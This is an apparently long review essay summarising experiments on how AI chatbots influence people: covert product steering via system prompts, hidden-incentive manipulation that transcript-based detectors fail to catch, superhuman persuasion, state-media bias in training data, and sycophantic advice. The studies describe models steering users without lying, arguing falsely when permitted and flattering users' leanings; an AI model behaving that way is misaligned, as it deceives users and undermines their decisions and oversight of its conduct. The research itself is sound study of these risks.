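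Werner and colleagues used real products and gave the model a milder aim. In January 2024, 528 people in Britain spent up to ten minutes with a shopping assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4, then said which of two Haruki Murakami novels they would buy. The researchers used the system prompt to instruct the assistant to favour one book subtly, stressing its strengths and playing down its weaknesses, but not to lie. *Norwegian Wood* was chosen by 70% of participants when the assistant favoured it and by 34% when the assistant favoured *Kafka on the Shore*.

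The researchers describe this as 36% of consumers switching. But they compared steering one way with steering the other, so a neutral assistant would probably have produced a result between 34% and 70%. If it fell halfway, steering changed the choice of about 18 people in 100. That is still a large effect for one paragraph of instructions, although nobody bought a book and the researchers had picked two similar novels so that few people would have a strong preference.

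One conversation shows how the assistant could steer without lying. A participant said they liked fantasy and crime novels, which pointed to *Kafka on the Shore*, where cats talk and fish rain from the sky. The assistant admitted this, but then suggested that it was exciting to venture outside one's usual genres. When the participant agreed, it praised their adventurous spirit and recommended *Norwegian Wood*, a realistic love story. A good bookseller might say the same things, but here the book had been decided on before the conversation began.

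About 39% of participants didn't notice any steering, even though the instructions said that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. Steering moved choices by about 45 percentage points among those who didn't notice it and by about 30 points among those who did. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, but steering clearly affected people who noticed it.

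### Why transcripts don't reveal who was persuaded

If a model can steer people without obvious tricks, software that searches conversations for them may miss the cases that matter. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested this with 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each person chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4o for five to ten rounds. In some conditions the model had a hidden incentive, either harmful or good for the user, and could use psychological tactics. On the investing question, the model with the harmful incentive promoted the view that investing more is generally beneficial, even at high risk.

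Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a chatbot. Their ratings moved up or down by an average of 15.7 points. People whose chatbot had a harmful incentive had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief.

Shen and colleagues then scored all the conversations using several existing methods for detecting manipulation or unethical persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs had moved. The ninth, a general persuasiveness score, had a correlation of only 0.14. Language models did better when asked directly to predict each person's new belief rating from the conversation and the old rating. Their predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46.

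The way change was measured may explain part of this failure. The measure counted the size of the change in either direction, so someone who recoiled from the chatbot's advice counted the same as someone who followed it. Some people also move a slider a few points for no reason. And a detector can be right that a transcript contains flattery even if the flattery didn't work. Still, a company that monitors its chatbot only for manipulative wording can't tell which conversations changed people's minds.

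Results look more clear-cut in tests with simulated users than in tests with people. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) had 13 models talk to GPT-4o, which played users with various weaknesses. The more manipulative a model's replies were, the less the simulated user resisted, with a correlation of −0.89. The studies of real people found no comparable correlation. Akbulut and colleagues also ran tests with simulated users and found manipulative tactics in 64.5% of replies from the model told to use them, more than twice the rate in conversations with people.

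*CogManip* is more useful for comparing models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest manipulation scores. GPT-5.4 scored lower although it was about as capable, which suggests that training can reduce manipulation without making a model less capable. Both harmful and benign system prompts also changed DeepSeek-V3.2's tactics considerably, so an operator's wording may matter as much as the choice of model.

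Users don't reliably notice dark patterns either. Shi and colleagues showed 34 people pairs of replies, one with a dark pattern and one without. The participants readily spotted a commercial agenda, a false claim to authority or a prying question. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, which they took for normal chatbot behaviour, and a few preferred the manipulative reply because it was comforting or convenient. With so few participants, the study can suggest which patterns people overlook but can't show how often they do.

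### Persuasion by weight of facts

Psychological tactics add little, and the best evidence suggests that models persuade mainly through information. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reviews two years of the institute's research, with more than 80,000 participants, and reports that AI systems can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. According to *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026), one of the studies involved 14,779 British adults. About 21% signed a real petition without talking to an AI, and about 40% signed after talking to a leading model for ten minutes.

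In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people. AI systems competed against ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were more persuasive even when the experts chose their subjects, did research in advance and could earn £1,000 bonuses. AI also raised nearly three times as much real money for Save the Children as canvassers from a fundraising firm did.

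The experts still lost after practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said at key moments. They drew with it only when the researchers limited it to human reply speed and message length. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage came from producing more information more quickly. This agrees with an earlier study cited by Akbulut and colleagues, in which the factual richness of a model's replies mattered more than the model's size or any tailoring to the individual.

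This finding makes it harder to call AI persuasion manipulation. Simon (2026) warns in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that people often confuse the two, and a model that changes people's minds by offering more facts seems to be persuading them.

But the facts have to be true, and people seem poor at telling when they aren't. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it and was allowed to lie. The model could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative than did those who heard the case against. In this experiment, an argument could persuade people merely by looking well supported.

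A large volume of information is also hard to check, and the earlier study on factual richness found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A person can check one claim about a fund's charges, but hardly anyone will check twenty in a ten-minute conversation, so what looks like reasoning may be mostly trust in a source that seems knowledgeable.

Telling a model to be truthful helps with part of this. When Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracies, presumably because it had little true evidence to offer. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. But a model can steer people without lying, for example by giving them true arguments for an expensive pension fund. Werner and colleagues told their shopping assistant not to lie, and DeepMind's model changed people's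 choice of fund despite instructions not to deceive anyone. Both steered people through what they selected and emphasized.

The number of facts in a reply doesn't settle whether it is manipulative. We still have to ask, as Klenk does, whether the model would have written the same reply if its aim had been to give reasons. The operator's paid recommendation to Ruth fails that test even if every sentence in it is true.

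### Does it work outside experiments?

All these studies recruited volunteers who had agreed to talk to a chatbot, many through paid online panels. People who mainly want to finish a study may accept a suggestion that they would resist if their own savings were at stake. The DeepMind study used invented funds, so participants knew nothing about them from experience or reputation that could counter the model's influence. Shen and colleagues measured beliefs only immediately after the conversation. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could undo the effect of an argument for a conspiracy theory.

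Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks these results probably don't carry over to ordinary life. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also doubts that they do, arguing that if AI were superhuman at persuasion, we should see it working for political campaigns and intelligence agencies, which can all use it, and that there is no evidence of this.

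That argument is strong for politics, because a campaign first has to get voters to talk to its chatbot, and they will also hear from its opponents, their friends and the news. It applies less well to commercial advice. Ruth opens the conversation herself, wants an answer, and may hear from nobody else before she fills in the form. Outsiders would also find a slanted recommendation hard to detect, since they would see only one fund selling somewhat better than another. The most convincing test would compare what an operator's real customers bought under two different system prompts. Operators could easily run this test, but outside researchers would need access to their sales records.

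## How does biased training influence users without anyone intending it?

The familiar fund appeared in Ruth's reply without anyone paying for it. Its name was common in the text the model learned from, and later training preserved that preference. Ruth adopted it because she had no view of her own. She got the reassuring reply because raters liked agreement and training rewarded it. Researchers have mostly tested the steps in these explanations one at a time, so the case for the whole depends on how well the separate findings fit together.

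### Skewed text

The clearest evidence that training text can slant a model comes from Chinese state media. China's Publicity Department scripts some newspaper articles, and the study app Xuexi Qiangguo distributes other approved ones. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for these articles in a large public collection of web text used for training. About 3.1 million of the collection's Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with the articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so excluding those sites would have left most of the matching documents in the training data.

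Waight and colleagues then gave an open model, Llama 2 13B, extra training on scripted articles, followed by standard post-training in English. After training on 6,400 articles, it answered Chinese questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news about the same events had a weaker effect, as did random Chinese web pages. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the model trained on scripted articles answered that it is not and cited China's "people's democracy".

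Because the researchers controlled the model's training text, this is good evidence of cause and effect. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in commercial models. Llama 2 had previously been trained on little Chinese text, so a few thousand articles probably affected it more than they would affect a model trained on a lot of Chinese.

For commercial models, the evidence is indirect. On a companion website, Waight and colleagues report that nine people compared Chinese and English replies to the same questions without knowing which was which. They rated the Chinese reply as more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language, models also described a country's government more favourably in that language where its press was less free. Both results could partly reflect what ordinary speakers of the language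 write independently of the state.

The Chinese government presumably wrote these articles to influence newspaper readers. Waight and colleagues think the articles' effect on models has so far been unintentional, but they warn that governments now have a reason to influence models on purpose.

Most training text was not written to bias a model. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used language models to sort the documents by political leaning. Only about 5% of the raw text leaned left or right, and in that portion left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1. The true imbalance may be larger, because the sorting missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones.

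Ceron and colleagues also compared the positions in the text with those of the models on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, and found an average correlation of 0.88. Both the text and the models had their weakest overall position on law and order. But each correlation rests on only eight issues and, as the researchers point out, doesn't prove that changing the text would change the model. The experiment with Llama 2 makes such an effect more plausible, at least for text with a strong and consistent message.

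### Skewed examples and ratings

Post-training uses far less text than pre-training, but developers choose it more deliberately. In OLMo 3's example answers, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than 6 to 1. In the pairs of better and worse replies used to train its preferences, the ratio was about 4.5 to 1. Political documents were rarer at these stages than in pre-training, so it is unlikely that anyone set out to teach the model politics. People who write or select helpful, polite answers may produce this mixture unintentionally.

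It is hard to say how much this second skew adds. The example answers took a significantly stronger position than the raw text on five of the eight issues. Yet the base model already leaned the same way as the finished one, and the correlation between text and model rose only from 0.91 to 0.96 when the example answers were added. Ceron and colleagues conclude that most of the match was already there after the first stage. However, they could follow only one family of models through every stage, and base models answer so erratically that their opinions are hard to measure. They also cite experiments in which researchers slightly shifted models' political leaning by training them towards chosen opinions. Those experiments show that post-training can change a model's politics on purpose, but not how much ordinary example answers and ratings change it by accident.

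### How to measure a slanted reply

Early tests treated the model like a respondent to an opinion poll. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions from American surveys and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Other researchers used questionnaires such as the Political Compass Test, which places people on a political map. These tests are easy to score, but hardly anyone asks a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree", and a model's choice often differs from the position it takes when it writes freely. Small changes in wording can change the results. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) cites a study in which the same models gave significantly different answers to political tests in English and Japanese.

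One way to check whether a model has a consistent position is to ask it the same thing in many ways. Ceron and colleagues took 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They wrote each statement in six forms, including its negation and its opposite, and combined these with 12 instructions, which gave 72 prompts per statement. They collected 30 answers to each prompt. If a model agrees with both "childcare should be free" and its opposite, its answers show a tendency to agree rather than a position on childcare.

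Another approach is to copy what people really ask for. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) collected 3,916 kinds of writing request from real conversations, such as "write a blog about", and combined them with 212 political issues. They tested eight models from 2024 on a large sample of these prompts and used another language model to sort the replies into categories ranging from wholly favourable to wholly critical. They counted a model as having a default stance on an issue if at least half its replies fell into the same category.

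Each of the eight models had a default stance on at least 70% of the 212 issues, with "neutral" counted as a stance. Counting only the issues where a model leaned for or against, the share was between 43% and 52%. Some of those leanings are welcome, since the issues included domestic violence and white supremacy. But most of the issues were contested, and the models leaned the same way on the vast majority of them. On 20 issues for which the researchers had American polling data, all the models were much closer to Democratic than to Republican voters.

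In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) avoid having to define the political centre. They ask a model to write passages for a policy, passages against it and neutral passages. They train a statistical classifier to tell the first two apart, then use it to find where the neutral passages fall between them. If the neutral passages on immigration are closer to the passages against it in one language than in another, then what the model writes as neutral differs between those languages.

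They did this with 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics, for about 74,000 passages in all. Differences between prompts on the same topic, in the same language and to the same model, accounted for 88% of the variation in where neutral passages fell. The share stayed that high at a temperature of 0, so the random draw of words doesn't explain it. Some of this is expected, because the prompts asked about different aspects of a topic, and an article on the costs of climate policy will differ from one on its benefits. But with this much variation, Ruth or a journalist with a screenshot can learn very little about a model's slant from a single reply.

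The remaining 12% followed a pattern. Language accounted for 62% of it and the choice of model for only 12%. No language leaned the same way on every topic, and two languages could be far apart on one topic but close together or reversed on another. The pattern also matched known differences in cultural values no better than chance, so these results don't show that a model takes on the outlook of the people who speak the language it is using.

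Different models again behaved alike. The average of ten models predicted the pattern of the eleventh with a correlation of 0.61, but all of them received the same translated phrases, so a quirk of translation could have pushed them in the same direction. Another language model judged whether the models had argued both sides equally well and found 14.5% of pairs uneven. The rate was highest for gender, immigration and climate change, and all 11 models favoured the same side. Other judges put the overall share as low as 3% but agreed on the topics and the direction.

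### Do people take on an AI's errors?

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with an invented disease. Participants looked at pictures of tissue with dark and light cells and decided whether each sample was diseased. For half the participants, a sample was diseased if most of its cells were dark, and for the other half, if most were light. Some participants also saw recommendations from a supposed AI, which were right for most samples but wrong for every sample with 40% dark cells and 60% light.

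In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who saw the AI's recommendations misjudged about two of the ten tricky samples, while those who worked alone misjudged fewer than one. The second and third experiments, with about 200 people each, tested what happened when the recommendations were withdrawn or introduced late. The table shows the share of tricky samples that people misjudged.

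| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: with AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: with AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

People kept making the errors after they stopped working with the AI. In the second experiment about half of the errors remained, and in the third the small drop could have been due to chance. People who had worked with the AI in the second experiment also showed its bias on samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which it had never judged. They classified 2.9 out of 5 of these in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.2 for the others.

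Doing the task alone first did not protect people from the AI's errors, although Vicente and Matute had expected it to. These participants' error rate rose from 7% to 37% once they began using the AI, as high as that of people who had used it from the start. They had just shown that they could apply the rule, and about four in five people in the experiment noticed that the AI made mistakes. Results varied widely between individuals, which suggests that some followed the AI almost every time and others hardly at all.

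These diagnoses had no real consequences, and people worked alone for only a few minutes afterwards, so the experiments can't show whether such errors last for weeks. The AI also showed only a coloured label and gave no reasons, and it wasn't a language model. A chatbot's reasons might make its errors more convincing, or might give people something to check.

### From a small bias to a larger one and back

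In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) let bias develop from people's own answers, whereas the researchers in the tissue experiments put it in themselves.

Fifty people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces for half a second at a time and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers. On new faces, half of which were again more sad, it chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

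The classifier amplifies a small bias in its labels when the faces don't help it predict them. If the labels are accurate apart from a few extra "sad" ones, the classifier can learn to read the faces, and its bias stays small. If the labels are pure noise and 53% of them are "sad", its best guess is "sad" every time. Glickman and Sharot tested both cases. A bias of 3 percentage points stayed at 3 with the accurate labels and grew to 50 with the noisy ones, meaning that the classifier called every group sad. When the classifier was trained on people's hurried judgements, the result fell in between. The mathematics of post-training is different, but there too a system that aims for the best single answer exaggerates a small bias.

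A new group of 50 people then did the task with the classifier as a partner. On their own, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the AI, they chose it 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% by the last block of trials. They gave these answers before seeing the AI's answer to the same faces, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying its answers.

Participants could also change an answer after seeing the AI's, and did so in 33% of trials where it disagreed with them, compared with 11% for people whose partner was another person. Much of this difference came from how the partner was labeled. When the researchers presented the AI as a person, people changed 17% of their answers after a disagreement, and when they presented a person as an AI, people changed 32%. In a parallel chain made up only of people, the last group learned no bias.

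Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but their experiment ran only one cycle. They did not train a second classifier on the new answers to see whether the bias kept growing. The bias can also shrink without AI. In the first group, the share of "more sad" answers fell from 57% to 52% after the first block with no AI involved, so people seem to correct themselves to some extent when left alone.

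The same process can also make people more accurate. In another task, people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. A biased algorithm made their estimates more biased, and an accurate one improved them by about the same amount. People felt the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, so they underestimated the effect of the biased one.

The last experiment used Stable Diffusion, an image generator with millions of users. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of its pictures showed white men. After looking at some of these pictures, people picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise. This experiment comes closer than the others to tracing the whole path from biased training to users' judgements, because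 the slant was in a real product and people's judgements shifted with it. However, it doesn't establish how the slant got into the product.

### Rewards for approval

Skewed text can push everyone who asks towards the same fund. Sycophancy pushes each person towards whatever she already favours.

A model can learn to flatter users without anyone asking for it. Suppose a rater compares two replies to Ruth's question about her chosen fund. One says that its charges are six times those of another fund in the scheme, and the other says that she has chosen sensibly. The rater's own pension isn't at stake, there is perhaps a minute to decide, and the friendly reply is more pleasant to read. The reward model is trained only on which reply won, not on why, so it may come to score agreement slightly higher, and further training then magnifies this bias.

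How far this influence can go depends on the period over which training counts rewards. Carroll and colleagues observe that a recommendation system can't get someone addicted in one step, but a capable system that optimises over many steps might change them gradually. A model rewarded one reply at a time has an incentive to please a user today. If developers reward it for how often she comes back over a year, it also has an incentive to make her need reassurance.

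In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) measured how common sycophancy is. They sent 102 models from 17 companies the same 60 opening messages, in which a user describes a decision and says which way she is leaning. On average across the messages, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. This fits the explanation that models learn sycophancy from ratings, but it doesn't rule out other explanations, such as training on agreeable example answers. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no increase in sycophancy since 2024, which counts against the fear that competition for users is making it steadily worse.

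### Sycophantic advice and 30 decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann's main experiment measured separately how sycophantic advice is and how it affects decisions. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as dividing money between a savings account and an investment fund, sharing money with a stranger, or working out a tax bill. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after a few minutes with a chatbot. The chatbot was either an ordinary one or one told to make them feel confident in their leaning. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

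The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. If people took this at face value, those with opposite leanings should have moved further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted this result.

Instead, the gap between the two groups shrank by 0.22 standard deviations when people talked to the ordinary chatbot, from about one standard deviation when they decided alone. In tasks with a correct answer, people also became slightly more accurate. Even a flattering adviser raises some objections and supplies some facts. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that people who expect flattery discount it.

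With the second chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the person's leaning, and the gap was about as wide as when people had no advice. The extra sycophancy therefore cancelled the benefit of having an adviser, as the reassuring reply did for Ruth, but it didn't push people to extremes.

People rated the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable. They gave these ratings after whole conversations about decisions they still had to make. A rater in post-training may instead compare two replies written for a stranger, so the two kinds of ratings may favor different behavior.

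This experiment can show only so much about bias from training data because it measured the distance between two groups. If a chatbot pushes everyone towards the same answer, people who started on opposite sides will end up closer together, and a shared slant will look like good advice. In the tasks with correct answers, the improved accuracy suggests that people learned something true. For decisions that depend on taste or values, we can't tell from convergence alone whether the chatbot informed people or pushed them all in the same direction.

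*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) tested both kinds of slant on opinions about ranked-choice voting, in which voters put candidates in order of preference. The AI's answers were slanted for or against it, and their tone was either neutral or highly sycophantic. The slant in the information strongly affected people's attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller, separate effect. People who already knew something about ranked-choice voting were less affected by both, which agrees with the finding that voters were easiest to sway about politicians they had never heard of. People who tended to think of machines as reliable were easier to sway. Surprisingly, people who trusted AI more beforehand were less susceptible to the slanted information.

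These results support the last link, from a slanted reply to a changed belief, but the researchers chose the slant. An accidental bias is likely to be milder and less consistent than one designed for an experiment, so its effect on any one person is probably smaller.

### Explaining a clinical trial

People deciding whether to join a clinical trial usually know very little about the treatment and may have to rely mostly on the text they read. TU Braunschweig's *New paper* describes how Rudra, Balke and colleagues used ChatGPT-5 to write consent information for a cancer drug's first trial in humans. They asked for one standard text, one strictly neutral text, and one that would subtly encourage people to enrol.

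The encouraging text emphasized close monitoring and the value of contributing to science. It left out serious risks that the other two texts disclosed, including bleeding and abnormal heart rhythm. Leaving out a risk of bleeding is a large change by any standard of informed consent, although TU Braunschweig presents this as a case of small shifts in language.

Because the researchers asked for the slant, this was deliberate steering. The standard text is more relevant to accidental bias, and it was reassuring because it mentioned the risks without any special instruction. But one text per instruction is very little evidence when wording alone can change a model's replies so much. A hospital would need to generate hundreds of standard texts and count how often they omit a serious risk. The study also didn't test whether any of the texts changed people's decisions to enrol. The researchers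 propose several safeguards, including making neutrality the default and having ethics committees keep a record of the prompts and replies.

### Isn't every source biased?

A defender of chatbots could point out that Ruth's uncle, newspaper and financial adviser also have a slant. Ceron and colleagues think complete political neutrality is impossible, because giving every opinion equal room would mean giving room to defenses of Nazism. A slant is therefore not a fault in itself, and a chatbot with a mild one may still be the best adviser Ruth can get.

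A chatbot's slant reaches far more people than one person's does, but so does the slant of a broadcaster or school textbook. The more important difference is that competing models tend to share their slant. If a thousand savers each ask a different relative for advice, the relatives will make different mistakes, and some of these will cancel out. Rival newspapers often lean in different directions, and many readers know which way. The political studies found much less variety among rival models, perhaps partly because their training text is so similar. The positions in the raw text behind Ceron and colleagues' three models had an average correlation of 0.96, even though the researchers had picked models whose data did not overlap. Someone who checks one chatbot against another may mistake their agreement for confirmation when both have learned from similar text.

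Models also separate a claim from its source. An article in a Chinese party newspaper carries the newspaper's name, so a reader can discount it. A chatbot may repeat the same claim without naming a source, an effect that Waight and colleagues compare to laundering.

But a shared slant is not necessarily an error. *IssueBench* and *Clash of Languages* measure which way models lean, not whether they are right, and models may agree because the evidence supports one side. If every chatbot recommended a cheap index fund to people starting their first job, that would be a shared slant and also good advice for most of them. Reaching more people increases the benefit of good advice as much as the harm of bad advice. But when the shared advice is wrong, people are less likely to hear anything different.

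## Does reliance on single answers weaken human agency?

Ruth will probably choose a pension fund only once, but she may ask the same chatbot something every day for years, such as whether to move flat, what to do about a rash, or how to reply to her sister. Critics worry about what this habit does to a person, even if each answer is harmless. Their argument has four steps:

1. Agency requires options, relevant information, reasons a person can examine, and the chance to revise a decision.
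2. A single answer from a black box supplies fewer of these than the person would otherwise have had.
3. People seldom ask for more.
4. So people who rely on such answers again and again lose some of their agency.

*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that a single response that looks comprehensive steers users towards popular perspectives without their knowing it, and makes the omitted perspectives especially hard to find. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compares chatbots with older sources of guidance. Clients had to work out what an oracle's vague pronouncement meant, whereas a chatbot's specific, confident answer leaves users much less to interpret. The paper presents this difference as a reason for research and doesn't measure the harm.

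### What people might lose

"Losing agency" can mean several things. Ruth might lose the feeling that her decisions are her own. She might lose a skill, such as working out what a 1% charge costs over thirty years. Or she might lose control over what happens to her, so that it no longer reflects what she wants.

A driver who always follows a satnav may forget how to read a map and still get where she wants to go. In the paid fund example, Ruth feels fully in control and can do arithmetic as well as ever, but she ends up about €24,000 poorer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, argues that losing a skill is disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. By this test, sailors who came to rely on GPS instead of the stars were not disempowered. Losing her arithmetic could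 disempower Ruth, because she would no longer be able to check what the chatbot tells her about charges.

### A chatbot against a voter guide

The second step of the argument compares a single answer with whatever the person would otherwise have used. Ash, Galletta and Opocher made this comparison in *BallotBot*, before California voted on ballot measures in November 2024. They asked 1,463 voters questions about a measure on the minimum wage, rent control or criminal penalties. Half could consult the relevant part of the state's official voter guide, and the other half could question a chatbot that drew its answers only from that guide.

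People with the chatbot correctly answered 89% of the questions whose answers lay deep in the guide, compared with 76% for people with the guide. The chatbot group was also less likely to be highly certain of a wrong answer (11% against 25%). The chatbot made no difference to accuracy on facts from the guide's first page or two.

The chatbot didn't seem to make people less curious either. When the researchers invited participants to look into a question of their own without pay, the chatbot group spent 44 seconds and the guide group spent 25, though both groups were equally likely to report finding an answer. As a measure of interest in the other propositions, 12% of the chatbot group clicked through to another source at the end, compared with 7% of the guide group.

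Ash and colleagues found no clear effect of the chatbot on which way people voted, but the estimates were imprecise and only 913 people completed the survey after the election, so this is weak evidence that there was none. The gain in knowledge from the chatbot didn't last. When people took a similar quiz a week later without either source, those who had used the chatbot scored about the same as the other group, and their written reasons for how they meant to vote were just as good.

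This is good evidence against the claim that getting answers from a chatbot always leaves people with less agency. A voter who gives up on page two of the 144-page official guide has been given all the options and reasons but can't use them. Good advice can let people do more, especially those who could never afford an adviser. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also lists easier access to complex topics in medicine and science among AI's benefits for autonomy.

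But BallotBot was an unusually favourable case. Its source contained an impartial analysis and the arguments on both sides, and its users knew where the answers came from. Ruth doesn't know what her chatbot drew on or whether anyone has checked it for balance. The trial supports giving people short answers from a source they can inspect, so the objection to black boxes still applies.

### Do people ask for more?

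Nobody seems to have counted how often people who receive one recommendation ask for others. BallotBot's users sent it about nine messages each, but they were being paid to answer questions.

The nearest evidence comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026). In one of its experiments, 308 people could use OpenAI's GPT-5 while solving fraction problems. Afterwards, 61% said they had mainly used it to get answers directly, 27% said they had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% said they hadn't used it. Fraction problems have one right answer, so there were no alternatives to request, but people could have asked for explanations, and most didn't mainly use the assistant for that.

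Even a small effort can discourage people from correcting an AI. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. People were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Asking about the other funds would take Ruth little work, but a confident paragraph gives her no reason to ask.

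### Do people stop trusting an assistant that keeps being wrong?

People can get by with incomplete answers if they learn which sources to doubt. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 tricky questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer.

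The table shows how many people adopted the assistant's answer in that fifth conversation. "Feedback" means the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation.

| Fifth question | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person was unsure; feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Person was unsure; no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Person was confident and correct; feedback | 67% | 21% |
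| Person was confident and correct; no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Trust generally started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. With feedback, people trusted the unreliable assistant less, although it still swayed many who were unsure. Without feedback, the assistant's accuracy made no clear difference to how much people trusted it.

In the earlier conversations, when participants who got no feedback disagreed with the assistant on questions they felt sure about, it persuaded them more often when its answer was true than when it was false. They could apparently spot some bad arguments, but this didn't make them more cautious about the assistant's next answer. In one experiment, participants without feedback followed the unreliable assistant's advice as much as the reliable one's, even though they afterwards rated the unreliable one as wrong more often.

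These assistants were trying to persuade, which most chatbots aren't, and the participants had no stake in the physics of canoes. A bare answer also had much less influence than a conversation. Among people who were confident and correct, a one-line hint changed 17% of answers and a conversation changed 42%. An answer is therefore not dangerous just because it is the only one given. Ruth's paragraph falls somewhere between a hint and a conversation, since it gives reasons but she doesn't argue with it.

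The finding about feedback matters most for Ruth. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet finds out at once whether the fix works. Ruth won't know clearly for decades how well her fund has done for her, and even then she won't easily know how well the other funds would have suited her. People can revise a decision only if they get some sign that they should reconsider it, and they get no such sign on many of the questions for which they most want advice.

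### Faith in a machine's predictions

A chatbot might also limit people's choices by seeming to know what they will do. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this on 1,305 people using a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI predicted that the person would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. The contents are already fixed when she chooses, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking Box B alone.

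In the larger of the first two studies, 42% to 45% of people took only Box B when they believed an AI had made a prediction, compared with 15% when a random device had filled the box. The AI didn't predict anything, and the researchers gave no information about its accuracy.

Philosophers disagree about whether giving up the $1 is a mistake. If the predictor is good enough, people who take only Box B tend to leave richer. With these prizes, that reasoning favours Box B alone only if the predictor is right more than two thirds of the time:

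3p > 1 + 3(1 − p), so p > 2/3

where p is the chance of a correct prediction. On average, people in the AI groups put its accuracy at about 62%, which is too low. Beliefs varied from person to person, but those who took one box and those who took both gave similar estimates, so a belief in the AI's accuracy can't explain the choice by itself.

In the last study, people played five rounds and saw the results. For one group the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so anyone who took only Box B found it empty. In the fifth round, 31% still took only Box B, about twice the share in the earlier study's random condition.

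The title overstates what these experiments show. Participants could always see both options, and Naito and Shirado didn't count how many futures anyone considered. People also reacted more strongly to human experts than to AI in a set of imaginary scenarios, where 37% gave up the sure benefit after an expert's prediction, compared with 27% after an AI's and 11% with no prediction. The experiments do show that some people will give up money because they think a machine has foreseen their choice. If a chatbot told Ruth that she was the kind of saver who panics when markets fall, she might plan around that description without asking what it was based on.

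### Losing skills

The evidence on skill includes surveys and experiments, and the surveys are much weaker. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a questionnaire about their own critical thinking. This could mean that AI weakens critical thinking, or that people who dislike thinking hard use more AI. They also cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after clinics introduced AI support. That study measured real work, but a comparison over time can't rule out that other changes at the clinics caused the drop.

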